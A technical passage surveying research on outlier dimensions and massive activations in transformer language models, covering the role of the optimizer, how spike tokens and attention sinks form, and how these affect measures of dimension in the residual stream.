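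To test whether frequency is a cause, Puccetti and colleagues trained three BERT-medium models from the same starting weights. The first model's training text had a separator after every sentence, and the second's had about a tenth as many. For the third, they replaced many common words with rare ones, which made word frequencies more even but also garbled the text.

| Training text | MNLI accuracy, full model | With the most damaging coordinate disabled |
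|---|---|---|
| Separator after every sentence | 79.6 | 66.9 |
| About a tenth as many separators | 79.2 | 47.4 |
| Separators kept, many common words replaced | 76.8 | 74.4 |

The third model supports the frequency account, although garbled text also made it a worse model. If separators matter because they are frequent, the second model is harder to explain, because the damage grew when there were fewer of them. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that this model relied more heavily on its only outlier dimension. The larger damage could also be due to chance, since each condition had only one training run.

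They also found two outlier dimensions in an image transformer. Disabling both lowered its accuracy on a 100-class task from 92.5% to 84.9%. This model reads patches of pixels rather than words, so skewed word frequencies can't be the general cause. They found no outlier dimensions in a protein model and an audio model, which they attribute to the models' very small vocabularies.

A third explanation is that the outlier coordinates store what the model needs for its task. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, fine-tuned eight models on five binary classification tasks. They then classified each sentence by whether the highest-variance coordinate in the fine-tuned model was above or below a threshold. In GPT-2, accuracy on QNLI, a test of whether a sentence answers a question, fell only from 87.8% with the full model to 85.9% with the single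 coordinate. It stayed at 91.4% in Pythia-410M, but fell from 90.1% to 69.7% in BERT and from 92.8% to 59.7% in RoBERTa.

BERT's fifth-largest outlier dimension did almost as well on QNLI as the whole vector, even though the largest failed. But fine-tuning trains a model to separate two classes, and the separation can show up in many coordinates at once. Other coordinates may therefore hold the same information, and this one may have had nothing to do with the task before fine-tuning. Rudman and colleagues' results also vary widely. In Pythia-410M, the same method scored 47.7% on another task, where the full model scored 71.9%.

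The position, frequency and attention results overlap a good deal because separators are frequent, attract attention and occur at typical positions. A coordinate that is large on separators will therefore correlate with all three properties. There is good evidence that outlier dimensions help BERT's attention heads treat such tokens differently, but much weaker evidence that they encode any one of these properties.

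### Why zeroing does so much damage

Timkey and van Schijndel's finding that dominant coordinates matter little to predictions conflicts less with *BERT Busters* than it seems to. The two papers agree that BERT is vulnerable, and their results for GPT-2 are similar. When Kovaleva and colleagues stopped the feed-forward blocks of a large GPT-2 from writing to the most damaging coordinate, the loss rose only from 3.0 to 3.2, but doing this for six coordinates at once increased perplexity (the exponential of the loss) more than 300-fold.

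The two studies disagree most clearly about XLNet. Kovaleva and colleagues found that disabling two coordinates raised its loss from 5.2 to 8.4, while Timkey and van Schijndel saw little effect. Kovaleva and colleagues chose coordinates by the damage they cause and zeroed both in all 12 layers. Timkey and van Schijndel chose them by their share of the cosine similarity and zeroed single coordinates in the last four layers. The two groups may therefore not have removed the same coordinates. The choice of layers also matters greatly in BERT, since an error in an early layer passes through every later one. Disabling both of BERT's outlier dimensions in every layer raises its loss from 2.30 to 4.53, but disabling them in only the last two layers raises it to 2.67.

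Zeroing also does two things at once, because it removes both the information in a coordinate and its average value. Write coordinate j as $x_j = m + \delta$, where m is its mean over tokens and δ is the part that varies, with standard deviation s. A later weight w turns this into $wm + w\delta$. The first term is the same for every token and acts as a bias. Setting the coordinate to zero removes both terms, while fixing it at m removes only the second. The average squared changes are

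$$\text{zeroing: } w^2(m^2 + s^2), \qquad \text{fixing at the mean: } w^2 s^2.$$

If a coordinate has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, zeroing it causes an average squared change 101 times as large as replacing it with its mean. Zeroing a coordinate that has the same value for every token could do great damage even though it carries no information about the text, because the later weights were trained with that constant in place.

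Zeroing a large coordinate in BERT also changes the vector's length, which adds to the problem because the next LayerNorm rescales the other coordinates. Suppose 767 coordinates have a typical size of 1 and one has the value 20. LayerNorm divides by a standard deviation of about 1.23. With the large coordinate zeroed, it divides by about 1, which makes the others 23% larger. Fixing the coordinate at its mean would mostly avoid this. Zeroing does not have this effect in GPT-2, where LayerNorm still divides by the original standard deviation.

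Kovaleva et al. and Puccetti et al. set the coordinates to zero. With a small change to their experiments, they could have replaced each coordinate with its mean instead, by setting the gain to zero and the bias to the coordinate's average value in that layer. Mean replacement might still have done harm, because the values of coordinates 308 and 381 vary with the token and appear to guide attention. But the rise in loss from 2.30 to 4.53 does not measure how much information they carry, because zeroing also removes their average values. If much of the damage came from losing these constants, the near-complete recovery after fine-tuning would be easy to understand, since training can restore them elsewhere.

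### Why a coordinate and not a mixture

None of the three accounts explains why the large values lie along single coordinates. If a model needs a direction that separates common tokens from rare ones, a mixture of all 768 coordinates would serve as well as a single one. It also doesn't seem to matter which coordinate the large values occupy. Kovaleva and colleagues noticed that the outlier dimensions in two published copies of BERT-base, from different repositories, are in different positions and have opposite signs.

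Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for whatever singles out the coordinates. They worked at the AI company Anthropic with a 200-million-parameter transformer whose residual stream has 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of these exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once on a test batch of 131,072 tokens. For a measure without an arbitrary threshold they used kurtosis, computed over the coordinates of one token's vector and then averaged over tokens:

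$$\text{kurtosis}(x) = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i - \mu)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2\right)^2},$$

where μ is the mean of the coordinates. The coordinates of a random direction behave like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. If features have random directions, their sum should also have a kurtosis of about 3. A single coordinate that dwarfs all the rest pushes the value up to nearly d. Some papers subtract 3 and call the result excess kurtosis.

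LayerNorm was the first suspected cause of the outlier dimensions, because it treats the all-ones direction differently and has a separate gain for each coordinate. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with an RMSNorm that has a single gain for the whole vector, so the normalization is the same along any set of perpendicular axes. The model reached the same loss as the original, and the kurtosis of its activations was as high or higher.

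The second possible cause was numerical precision. Computers store these numbers with 16 or 32 bits and lose accuracy when adding large values to small ones, so a model might benefit from keeping large values in separate coordinates. Elhage and colleagues rotated every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream of the trained model. The loss, about 3.02 before the rotation, changed by less than it does between two training runs with different random seeds. A trained model therefore works just as well with its large values spread over all the coordinates.

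Precision could still matter during training. To test this, they trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks. In the first, all blocks shared one rotation, so they worked along common axes different from the residual stream's. In the second, every read and every write had its own rotation. Both models reached essentially the same loss as the original, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was almost exactly 3. The large values reappeared along the blocks' shared axes in the first model, but only slight traces of them remained in the second. The alignment thus arises when many blocks train along the same axes, and it gives the model no measurable advantage.

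This left Adam, the optimizer that trained the model. Plain gradient descent (SGD) moves the parameters in the direction opposite to the gradient. Adam rescales each entry separately:

$$\Delta\theta_i = -\eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}},$$

where $m_i$ is a running average of the gradient for parameter i, $v_i$ is a running average of its square, and η is the learning rate. On the first step, each entry has size η whatever the size of its gradient. A gradient of (1, 0.1) points about 6 degrees from the first axis, but Adam's step lies at 45 degrees to it. If the first axis instead lay along the gradient, Adam would step exactly along it. The choice of axes therefore changes what Adam learns, while it makes no difference to SGD in a model that has no preferred axes. Elhage and colleagues blamed Adam only provisionally, since they had reached it by elimination.

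### Training without Adam

In the forum post *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories with Adam and with SGD plus momentum. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD. They trained both to the same loss, which took SGD about 16 times as many steps.

Kaul and colleagues tested more optimizers on a 130-million-parameter GPT-2 and designed a new one, OrthoAdam, which keeps Adam's speed without its bias toward the coordinate axes. OrthoAdam applies a fixed random rotation to each gradient, computes Adam's step along the rotated axes and rotates the step back. They combined it with a single gain in the normalization layer, as in the Anthropic experiment, and a softmax with an extra 1 in the denominator, which lets an attention head attend to nothing.

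| Optimizer | Gains in the normalization layer | Modified softmax | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | one per coordinate (RMSNorm) | yes | 230 | 26.6 |
| Adam | single | yes | 140 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | single | yes | 71 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum, 8 times longer training | single | yes | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum, 8 times longer training | single | yes | 3.2 | 33.4 |
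| OrthoAdam | single | yes | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | single | no | 323 | 27.3 |
| OrthoAdam | one per coordinate (RMSNorm) | yes | 381 | 26.7 |
| OrthoAdam | one per coordinate (LayerNorm) | yes | 188 | 26.6 |

RMSProp divides by $\sqrt{v_i}$ but uses no running average of the gradient, while SGD with momentum uses the average but does not divide. Kurtosis is high with RMSProp and low with SGD with momentum, which suggests that the division is the main cause of high kurtosis. SGD with momentum also reached the best perplexity, though after much longer training, so a good model does not need outlier dimensions.

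The last three rows suggest that Adam is not the only cause of outliers. Kaul and colleagues show that when each coordinate has its own gain, outliers return even under OrthoAdam, which removes Adam's dependence on the coordinate axes. Elhage and colleagues had already shown that outliers appear under Adam even without these gains. Either Adam's dependence on the axes or separate gains can apparently cause outliers. Separate gains don't expand what a finished model can compute, but they can change how it trains.

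The softmax also affects the outliers, despite Kaul and colleagues' claim that the attention pattern is unrelated to them. In longer training runs of the 130-million-parameter GPT-2, OrthoAdam alone lowered the kurtosis from 142 to 20 on tokens after the first, but only from 515 to 446 on the first token. In a Llama-2-style model of the same size, OrthoAdam alone barely changed the kurtosis on the first token or on later tokens, where it stayed at about 170. Only OrthoAdam combined with the modified softmax lowered both values, to 4.2 on the first token and 6.9 on later tokens.

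The combination also works at a larger scale. In Kaul and colleagues' 1.4-billion-parameter GPT-2, the average kurtosis of the first token fell from 1,657 to 3.1 and that of the other tokens from 352 to 3.0. Perplexity went from 13.4 to 13.3, a difference in loss of less than 0.01.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained another 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. They replaced Adam with Muon, an optimizer that rescales the update to a whole weight matrix instead of each entry. They also used a single normalization gain and added a learned projection after the embedding. Excess kurtosis was 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 in standard models, and the training overhead was only 2%. With numbers stored in just 4 bits, the model averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5 for a model trained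 with Adam. These scores reflect both the model's quality and its tolerance for rounding, which large outliers make much less accurate. Park and colleagues changed three things together, so their result also does not isolate the optimizer's effect, but it does show that a model can train on a trillion tokens without developing these outliers.

### The same coordinates in newer weights

In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) searched the attention weights of 11 models for coordinates that the blocks read from or write to with unusually large weights. They counted a coordinate as persistent if the norm of its weights was more than four standard deviations above the average in at least three layers. The newest models, such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, date from 2024.

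BERT's two outlier dimensions, 381 and 308, appear again in the attention block's weights, where they have different roles. Coordinate 381 has large query weights in seven layers and large key weights in eight, so it affects which tokens attend to each other. Coordinate 308 stands out in the output weights of eight layers, where the attention block writes to the residual stream. In three other models, a coordinate stands out in the output weights of every layer: 588 in RoBERTa (12 layers), 3840 in the first Llama (32 layers) and 1512 in Llama 2 (32 layers). BERT has 11 persistent coordinates out of 768, Llama-2-7B has 54 out of 4,096 and Llama-3-8B has 164 out of 4,096.

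Large weights don't necessarily produce large activations. In a pre-norm model, a large weight that reads from the residual stream may only compensate for a small gain in the preceding normalization layer. Dewage and colleagues removed large weights and singular values in bulk, but did not disable single coordinates as Kovaleva and colleagues had. The results from Dewage and colleagues show that training still affects some coordinates differently from the rest in models from 2024, but they don't show that Llama 3 would fail without those coordinates.

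### What alignment says about dimensions

The number of dimensions the residual stream uses does not depend on whether a dominant direction lies along a coordinate. Rotating the vectors changes the kurtosis but not the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix, so every measure of dimension based on variance stays the same. When Elhage and colleagues applied a random rotation to the activations of their original model, the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3.

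A low kurtosis under OrthoAdam could therefore mean that a dominant direction is still there but no longer lies along a coordinate. Training with OrthoAdam and the modified softmax also made the first token's vector much shorter. In Kaul and colleagues' largest model, the vector's largest coordinate averaged 56,798 across layers with Adam and 182 with the new training. A vector's length is at most √d times its largest coordinate, so the second vector would need at least about 97,000 coordinates to be as long as the first, far more than a model of this size has. The vector may still vary mostly along one direction, because neither its length nor the kurtosis determines how the variance is spread. Measuring that spread requires the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix.

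The number of special coordinates gives a rough limit on how much capacity a model would lose if its features had to avoid them. For BERT-base's two outlier dimensions, the loss is as small as for the dominant coordinates of GPT-2 and XLNet. If features in Llama-3-8B had to avoid all 164 coordinates that Dewage and colleagues list, 3,932 of 4,096 would remain, and the exponent in the number of nearly orthogonal directions would fall by 4%.

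## Massive activations on the first token of Llama and Pythia

BERT's outlier dimensions are large on many tokens at once, but in Llama, Pythia and many other later models, the most extreme values in the residual stream occur in a few coordinates of very few tokens, nearly always including the first token of the text. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) named these values massive activations and loosely defined them as values larger than 100 in absolute value and at least about 1,000 times the median absolute value in the same layer.

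For a short sentence, Llama 2 7B has about 40,000 activations in each layer, and at most four of them are massive. In one example, these four have magnitudes of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the median is 0.2. The massive activations are in coordinates 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. Llama 2 13B has only two, both on the first token. In Mixtral 8x7B, the largest value reaches 7,100, and words such as "and" and "of" can also have massive activations. Tokens with massive activations are called spike tokens.

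Massive activations and outlier dimensions are different things, at least in Llama 2. Sun and colleagues (2024) searched the 7B and 13B models for outlier dimensions, which are coordinates that are large on many tokens and in many layers. They found 10 in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model, none of which carried massive activations.

### Four values the model cannot lose

The BERT studies set outlier dimensions to zero, which removes both a coordinate's average value and any information it carries. Sun and colleagues (2024) separated the two effects. They set the massive activations either to zero or to their average over 100 text sequences in the layer where they first appear, then ran the remaining layers.

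| Model | Massive activations | Perplexity on WikiText | Average accuracy on five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Llama 2 7B | set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| Llama 2 7B | set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| Llama 2 13B | unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Llama 2 13B | set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Llama 2 13B | set to their average | 4.88 | 71.92% |

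Setting the same number of typical values to zero did not hurt the model's performance. The model therefore depends on the massive activations, even though they carry almost no information about the text. They act like a bias, a constant that the model adds regardless of the input.

Massive activations are not perfectly constant, however. The largest one in Llama 2 7B averages 2,557, and its standard deviation is 141, which is 700 times the median value in the layer. Surprisingly, removing this variation does not hurt the model's performance, because of how RMSNorm acts on a spike token.

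### How one feed-forward block makes a spike

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations through seven Llama and Qwen models. Llama 2 7B has 64 blocks, two in each of its 32 layers. Block 4, the feed-forward block of the second layer, adds the extreme values, or spike, to the residual stream. The values that later blocks write to the same coordinates are typically a hundred to a thousand times smaller, so the spike persists through the middle of the network. Block 62 then cancels the spike by writing values of about the same size and opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model with 72 blocks, the spike appears at block 14, and blocks 70 and 72 remove it.

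The feed-forward blocks of these models compute

$$\mathrm{FFN}(h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h) \odot W_{\text{up}}h\big), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where h is the normalized vector of one token. SiLU returns almost exactly z when z is large and positive. Sun and colleagues (2026) found that it does so for spike tokens in the block that creates the spike, so it can be left out of the formula. Each hidden unit i then multiplies two dot products, and output coordinate k becomes a quadratic function of h:

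$$\mathrm{FFN}(h)_k \approx \sum_i W_{\text{down}}^{(k,i)}\,(g_i \cdot h)(u_i \cdot h),$$

where $g_i$ and $u_i$ are row i of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$. For the coordinates that spike, $W_{\text{down}}$ has unusually large entries for a few hidden units, and in those units $g_i$ and $u_i$ are nearly parallel. The product of the two dot products is then close to a square. One direction s dominates the whole sum, which leaves

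$$\mathrm{FFN}(h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot h)^2 = \lambda_k\, d \cos^2(s, h).$$

The last step uses the length of h, which is √d after RMSNorm when the learned gains are moved into the weight matrices. If h points in a random direction, $d\cos^2(s,h)$ averages 1. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, it is 1,024 when h has a cosine of 0.5 with s, and 4,096 when the two are perfectly aligned. Alignment with the trigger direction s can therefore make the output thousands of times larger, before counting the unusually large factor $\lambda_k$.

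All the coordinates that spike have nearly the same trigger direction, so they spike together and in fixed proportions. The four values in Llama 2 7B fit this account. If the two largest belong to one token and the other two to another, the ratios within each token are 2,622/1,547 = 1.69 and 802/477 = 1.68.

In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the spike of Qwen3-4B emerges in a single layer. The RMSNorm before that layer's feed-forward block has large gains on just those coordinates in which the first token is strong. The feed-forward block does most of the amplification, and the gains help set its scale. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) attribute control of the spike to a single coordinate of the block's input. Once this coordinate is large enough (or small enough, depending on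 the model), the block's output approaches a quadratic form that mixes a few columns of $W_{\text{down}}$. The two descriptions are compatible if s points mostly along one coordinate axis, but quadratic amplification would work equally well with a trigger direction that mixes many coordinates.

GPT-2 and Pythia use an older feed-forward block that does not multiply two linear functions, so the derivation does not apply to them directly. Models with this older block can still develop spikes. Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with it, and the largest value was 3,369, compared with 3,818 for the same model with the newer block.

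### Why almost any first token will do

Sun and colleagues (2026) put every token in each model's vocabulary in the first position and checked whether it became a spike token. The share of tokens that did ranged from 98.40% in the Qwen2.5 models to 99.93% in the Qwen3 models, and was 99.77% in Llama 3 8B. The same tokens rarely spike later in a text.

The first token is special because it can attend only to itself. A softmax over a single score is always 1, so each attention head gives the token's own value vector a weight of 1. The whole attention block reduces to a fixed matrix,

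$$\mathrm{Attn}(h) = W_{VO}\,h,$$

which is the same for every text. Training can shape this matrix so that it moves whatever stands in first position toward the trigger direction. A later token also receives material from the tokens before it, in proportions that depend on the context, so no fixed matrix acts on it.

At this stage, the vectors of different first tokens only need a sizeable component along s, which the quadratic amplifier then makes dominant. Sun and colleagues (2026) found that the vectors still differ from one another just before the block that creates the spike and are nearly parallel after it. Most of the exceptions are rare characters from scripts with little training text. Their embeddings are still close to their random starting values, and the matrix apparently fails to turn them far enough.

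The attention block acts on full stops and line breaks almost as it acts on the first token, but for a different reason. Their embeddings are nearly parallel to the vector of RMSNorm gains, which makes their normalized vectors unusually long. As a result, many heads in the early layers attend mostly to the token itself at these positions, whatever came before it.

Some models, including Llama, normally put the same special token at the start of every text, which could by itself make the first token's vector constant. Qwen3-4B doesn't use such a token, but Shi and colleagues found that its first token's vector still had nearly the same direction across inputs from different tasks once the spike had formed. The vector kept that direction through the later layers.

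### What RMSNorm does to a spike token

The blocks after the spike read a normalized copy of the vector. Take a vector with 4,096 coordinates, of which one is 2,400 and the others have a typical size of 0.5. RMSNorm divides it by

$$\sqrt{\frac{4095 \times 0.5^2 + 2400^2}{4096}} \approx 37.5.$$

Without the spike, RMSNorm would divide by 0.5, and the ordinary coordinates would come out at 1. The spike makes them 75 times smaller, about 0.013. The spike itself comes out at 64.0, which is the square root of 4,096 and the largest value RMSNorm can produce before it applies the gains.

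The spike now holds 99.98% of the squared length. Two such tokens have a cosine similarity of about 0.9998 even if their other 4,095 coordinates are unrelated, so the blocks that read them receive practically the same input. The information about the word remains in the residual stream, but the middle layers read it at 1/75 of its usual strength.

RMSNorm also removes most of the variation in the spike. If the spike is 2,541 instead of 2,400, it still comes out at 64.0. This explains why setting massive activations to their average does no harm, because the following blocks receive almost the same vector either way. With two massive coordinates, their ratio could still vary, but the shared trigger direction keeps it nearly fixed. Setting the spike to zero, however, makes the ordinary coordinates 75 times larger after normalization and replaces a nearly constant vector with one that differs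 from text to text.

### From a constant vector to an attention sink

The normalized vector is nearly constant, so the key vector that each attention head computes from it is also nearly constant. Sun and colleagues (2026) report that the keys of spike tokens usually occupy only one or two of the head's 128 dimensions. In many heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens, so the first token gets the highest attention score for almost any text.

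A token can receive most of the attention even if its score is only moderately higher than the others. If the first token's score is 6 higher than that of each of 100 other tokens, its weight is $e^6/(e^6+100)$, or about 80%. A token that receives this much attention regardless of its meaning is called an attention sink. In Llama 2 7B, the massive activations appear in the output of layer 2, and from layer 3 onward most of the attention goes to the two spike tokens.

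A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. Sinks are useful for this because they tend to have unusually small value vectors, so attending to them adds little to the head's output. Sun and colleagues (2024) isolated what the spike tokens of Llama 2 7B contribute to the attention output and found that it was nearly the same for every token that attended to them, and similar across texts. The spike tokens therefore add a small constant to the output instead of information about the first word.

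The model does not seem to need its sinks at full strength. Shi and colleagues masked some of the coordinates with the largest RMSNorm gains at the input to attention, which weakened the sinks without removing them. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, accuracy rose from 53.8% to 54.3% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 86.7% to 87.5% on a set of science questions. These improvements are small, but accuracy should have fallen if the model relied on the exact strength of its sinks.

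Sinks do not require large spikes either. A spike is one way to give a token a constant key, but models trained with other normalization layers can have many sinks and only small spikes.

### Why the values grow so large

It is easier to explain why a constant vector would be useful to a model than why producing one would require a coordinate of 2,400. If the spike in the same example were 240, RMSNorm would divide by 3.8. The spike would come out at 63.4, compared with 64.0 for the spike of 2,400, and would hold 98% of the squared length. Making the spike ten times larger changes the next block's input very little, so the role of spikes in the forward computation does not yet explain their size.

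Sun and colleagues (2024) attribute massive activations to the model's need for a bias in its attention blocks. The first token is a good place to store this bias because every later token can attend to it, and full stops are also suitable because they carry little meaning. To test this explanation, they trained a small GPT-2 in which every head had an extra learned key and value that did not belong to any token. Massive activations did not develop, and the model performed as well as the standard one. Each attention head in GPT OSS, an open model from OpenAI, has a learned score that can take up unneeded attention, but no learned value, and the model still has massive activations. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the model needs them because the score alone cannot supply a bias.

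Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look for the cause of the size in the backward pass, the part of training that computes how each value should change to reduce the loss. If token t gives token s the attention weight $a_{ts}$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the value vector of s is

$$\nabla_{v_s} = \sum_{t \geq s} a_{ts}\, g_t,$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient that arrives at the head's output for token t. A sink therefore collects gradients from all the tokens that attend to it. Suppose 1,000 tokens each give it a weight of 0.5. If their gradients are equal, the sum is 500 times as large as one of them, and if they are unrelated, it is about 16 times as large. In pretrained and newly trained models, Chen and colleagues found that the gradient at the first token's normalized vector was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens.

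This gradient reaches the residual stream through RMSNorm, which multiplies it by at most the largest gain divided by the root mean square of the vector. In the example with the spike of 2,400, the root mean square rises from 0.5 to 37.5, which lowers this limit by a factor of 75. A spike of 240 would lower it by a factor of only 7.6. Unlike the forward computation, the backward pass keeps changing as the spike grows.

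To test the idea, Chen and colleagues multiplied each value vector v by $\|v\|^2/(\|v\|^2 + C)$, where C is a learned positive number. This weakens the gradients of short value vectors, such as those of sink tokens. In a 300-million-parameter model, the first token's gradient fell from about 40 times its neighbours' average to 5.6 times. The massive activations shrank markedly, while the attention sinks remained. Because the scaling also shortens the value vectors, they trained a second model in which they changed only the gradients and left the forward computation as it was, and the massive activations shrank in that model too.

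This is good evidence that the gradients at the sink affect the size of the spike, though only in Llama-style models of up to 1 billion parameters. It is less clear how training produces this remedy, since an optimizer reduces the loss, not the size of gradients. Possibly the reason is geometric: RMSNorm's output doesn't depend on the length of its input vector, so the gradient with respect to that vector is perpendicular to it (apart from the effect of a tiny constant in the denominator), and a step perpendicular to a vector always makes it longer. But training changes the weights and only indirectly the vectors, so this is only a suggestion.

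Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a basic model with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The sink ratio is the share of attention heads that give one token in the first half of a 64-token text more than 30% of their attention on average.

| Training | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
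| 200 billion tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |
| Loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Loss only on positions 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |

If sinks cause the gradients that spikes absorb, more sinks should go with larger spikes. But training for longer raised the sink ratio and halved the largest activation, and leaving early positions out of the loss had the reverse effect. The last two rows are weak evidence against the gradient account, however, because the sink ratio covers only the first 64 tokens, where those models were never trained to make predictions. They could have strong sinks later in the text. The number of sinks also doesn't measure the size of the gradients they collect.

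Removing weight decay, another candidate cause of spikes, raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275. Spikes therefore don't require weight decay, which in this experiment limited their size. One might expect the opposite, because weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, and a model with small weights might need large activations to produce the same effect.

The amplifier helps explain this result because its factor $\lambda_k$ contains a product of weights from three matrices. Shrinking all three by 10% reduces the factor by 27%. If the alignment with s stays the same, the larger spike needs weights only about 48% larger in each matrix. Weight decay might still encourage a model to store a constant in one large activation instead of many weights, but that would explain where the constant is stored, not why the activation reaches the thousands.

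The bias and gradient accounts can both be right. A model may create a constant vector because its attention heads need one, and the gradients that accumulate at the resulting sink may then make the vector grow far larger than the heads need.

### One large token compresses the whole matrix

In the middle layers of many language models, measures of dimension fall sharply and recover near the end. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues show that a single spike token is enough to cause this. They stack the vectors of one text's tokens as the rows of a matrix X, without centring. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector $x_0$, R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and $\theta_i$ the angle between $x_0$ and $x_i$. Their theorem states that

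$$\sigma_1^2 \geq M + \alpha R, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i \neq 0}\|x_i\|^2\cos^2\theta_i.$$

The squared largest singular value $\sigma_1^2$ is the largest total squared length that the rows have along any one direction. Along the direction of $x_0$, that total is M + αR, so $\sigma_1^2$ is at least M + αR. Since the squared singular values add up to M + R, the share of the largest is at least (M + αR)/(M + R).

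If the first token has norm 1,000 and the other 999 have norm 10, then M is 1,000,000 and R is 99,900. Even if the other tokens are all perpendicular to the first, so that α is zero, one direction holds 1,000,000/1,099,900, or 91%, of the total squared length.

This does not show how the other 999 tokens are spread. Suppose their vectors are all perpendicular. Without centring, the participation ratio and effective ranks of these 999 vectors are all 999. With the first token included, the singular values have the same proportions as in the earlier example of a loud coordinate, so the participation ratio again falls to 1.2, even though the 999 vectors have not changed.

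Centring does not help, because here it subtracts only a thousandth of the large vector from each row and leaves the first token with a norm of about 999. Longer text lowers the guaranteed share, from 91% with 999 ordinary tokens to 50% with 9,999, so the same model can look more or less compressed depending on how much text follows each first token.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured the effect in models from 410 million to 120 billion parameters. They used an entropy equal to the natural logarithm of the effective rank with g = 2. On school mathematics problems, the entropy fell in the same layers where the first token's norm rose, and the changes in the two had a correlation of −0.9. In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, the lower limit on $\sigma_1^2$ was nearly equal to its measured value, so the spike token accounts for almost all of the largest singular value there. The pattern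 appeared at around step 1,000 of Pythia's 143,000 training steps.

They also ran Llama 3 8B without what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the first token. That token's norm then stayed within twice that of the other tokens, when it is normally at least a hundred times as large. Entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and the share of heads with a sink on the first token fell from at least 85% to zero. In Pythia 410M, where the spike grows in several stages, they had to intervene in four layers to remove the compression. Limiting the largest activation in Pythia to a fixed range also raised the entropy and generally weakened the sinks, though its effect on the sinks was less predictable.

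The unit of these entropies is uncertain. If they are in bits, 0.5 means an effective rank of 1.4 and 0.02 means 1.01, so the tokens would still be extremely compressed without the spike. But the plots for the unmodified models show normalized entropy, which usually means entropy divided by its maximum. If these two values are also normalized, they would correspond to effective ranks of about 14 and 1.1 for a text of 200 tokens.

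### Are the other tokens compressed?

The ablation shows that the spike causes the drop in entropy, but it doesn't measure the other tokens' vectors as they are in the normal model. Removing the spike in the first layer changes all later attention, and so changes every other token's vector. In Llama 2, setting massive activations to zero ruins the predictions, so the altered model may also be a poor guide to the normal one.

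Gemma 7B shows that the entropy can depend very little on the directions of ordinary tokens. Its first token has a large norm from the start, and the early layers create the imbalance by shrinking the other tokens' vectors. Dividing the lengths of all the other vectors by 10 reduces R by a factor of 100 and makes the matrix look far more compressed, but leaves the angles between those vectors the same. RMSNorm would also undo this scaling before the next block receives the vectors.

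Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues nevertheless think the compression serves a purpose. In their account, the first fifth of the layers mixes information between tokens. The middle layers, up to about 85% of the depth, use attention sinks to stop most of this mixing and keep a few dominant directions that carry the general context. The last layers bring the norms of the tokens closer together and refine the prediction of the next word. As evidence, they compare how well each layer does on different tasks. Linear classifiers trained on the vectors do best at 25 to 75% of the depth. On 32 tasks that use a vector to represent a whole text, the middle layers beat the early and late ones by 10 to 20%. Predictions of the next word improve most near the end.

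These results show that middle layers hold useful information in an accessible form, but they don't show that low entropy is the reason. The entropy describes how the tokens within one text differ, and one spike token can determine it. A classifier compares vectors from different texts. If its input is the last token's vector, the first token's spike isn't included. If its input is an average over all tokens, the spike adds nearly the same vector to every text, which a bias can subtract. The compression could help only if the ordinary tokens also lost dimensions, which the theorem does not imply.

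The spike takes up little of the space available for features, occupying two of 4,096 coordinates in Llama 2 7B. Even if no feature could use those two on any token, the exponent in the number of nearly orthogonal directions would fall by only 0.05%. The lost capacity is concentrated at one or two positions in each text, where the middle layers can read little besides the constant. The number of dimensions the other tokens use has to be measured separately, with the spike tokens excluded.

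## How much of the residual stream Llama-3.1-8B uses

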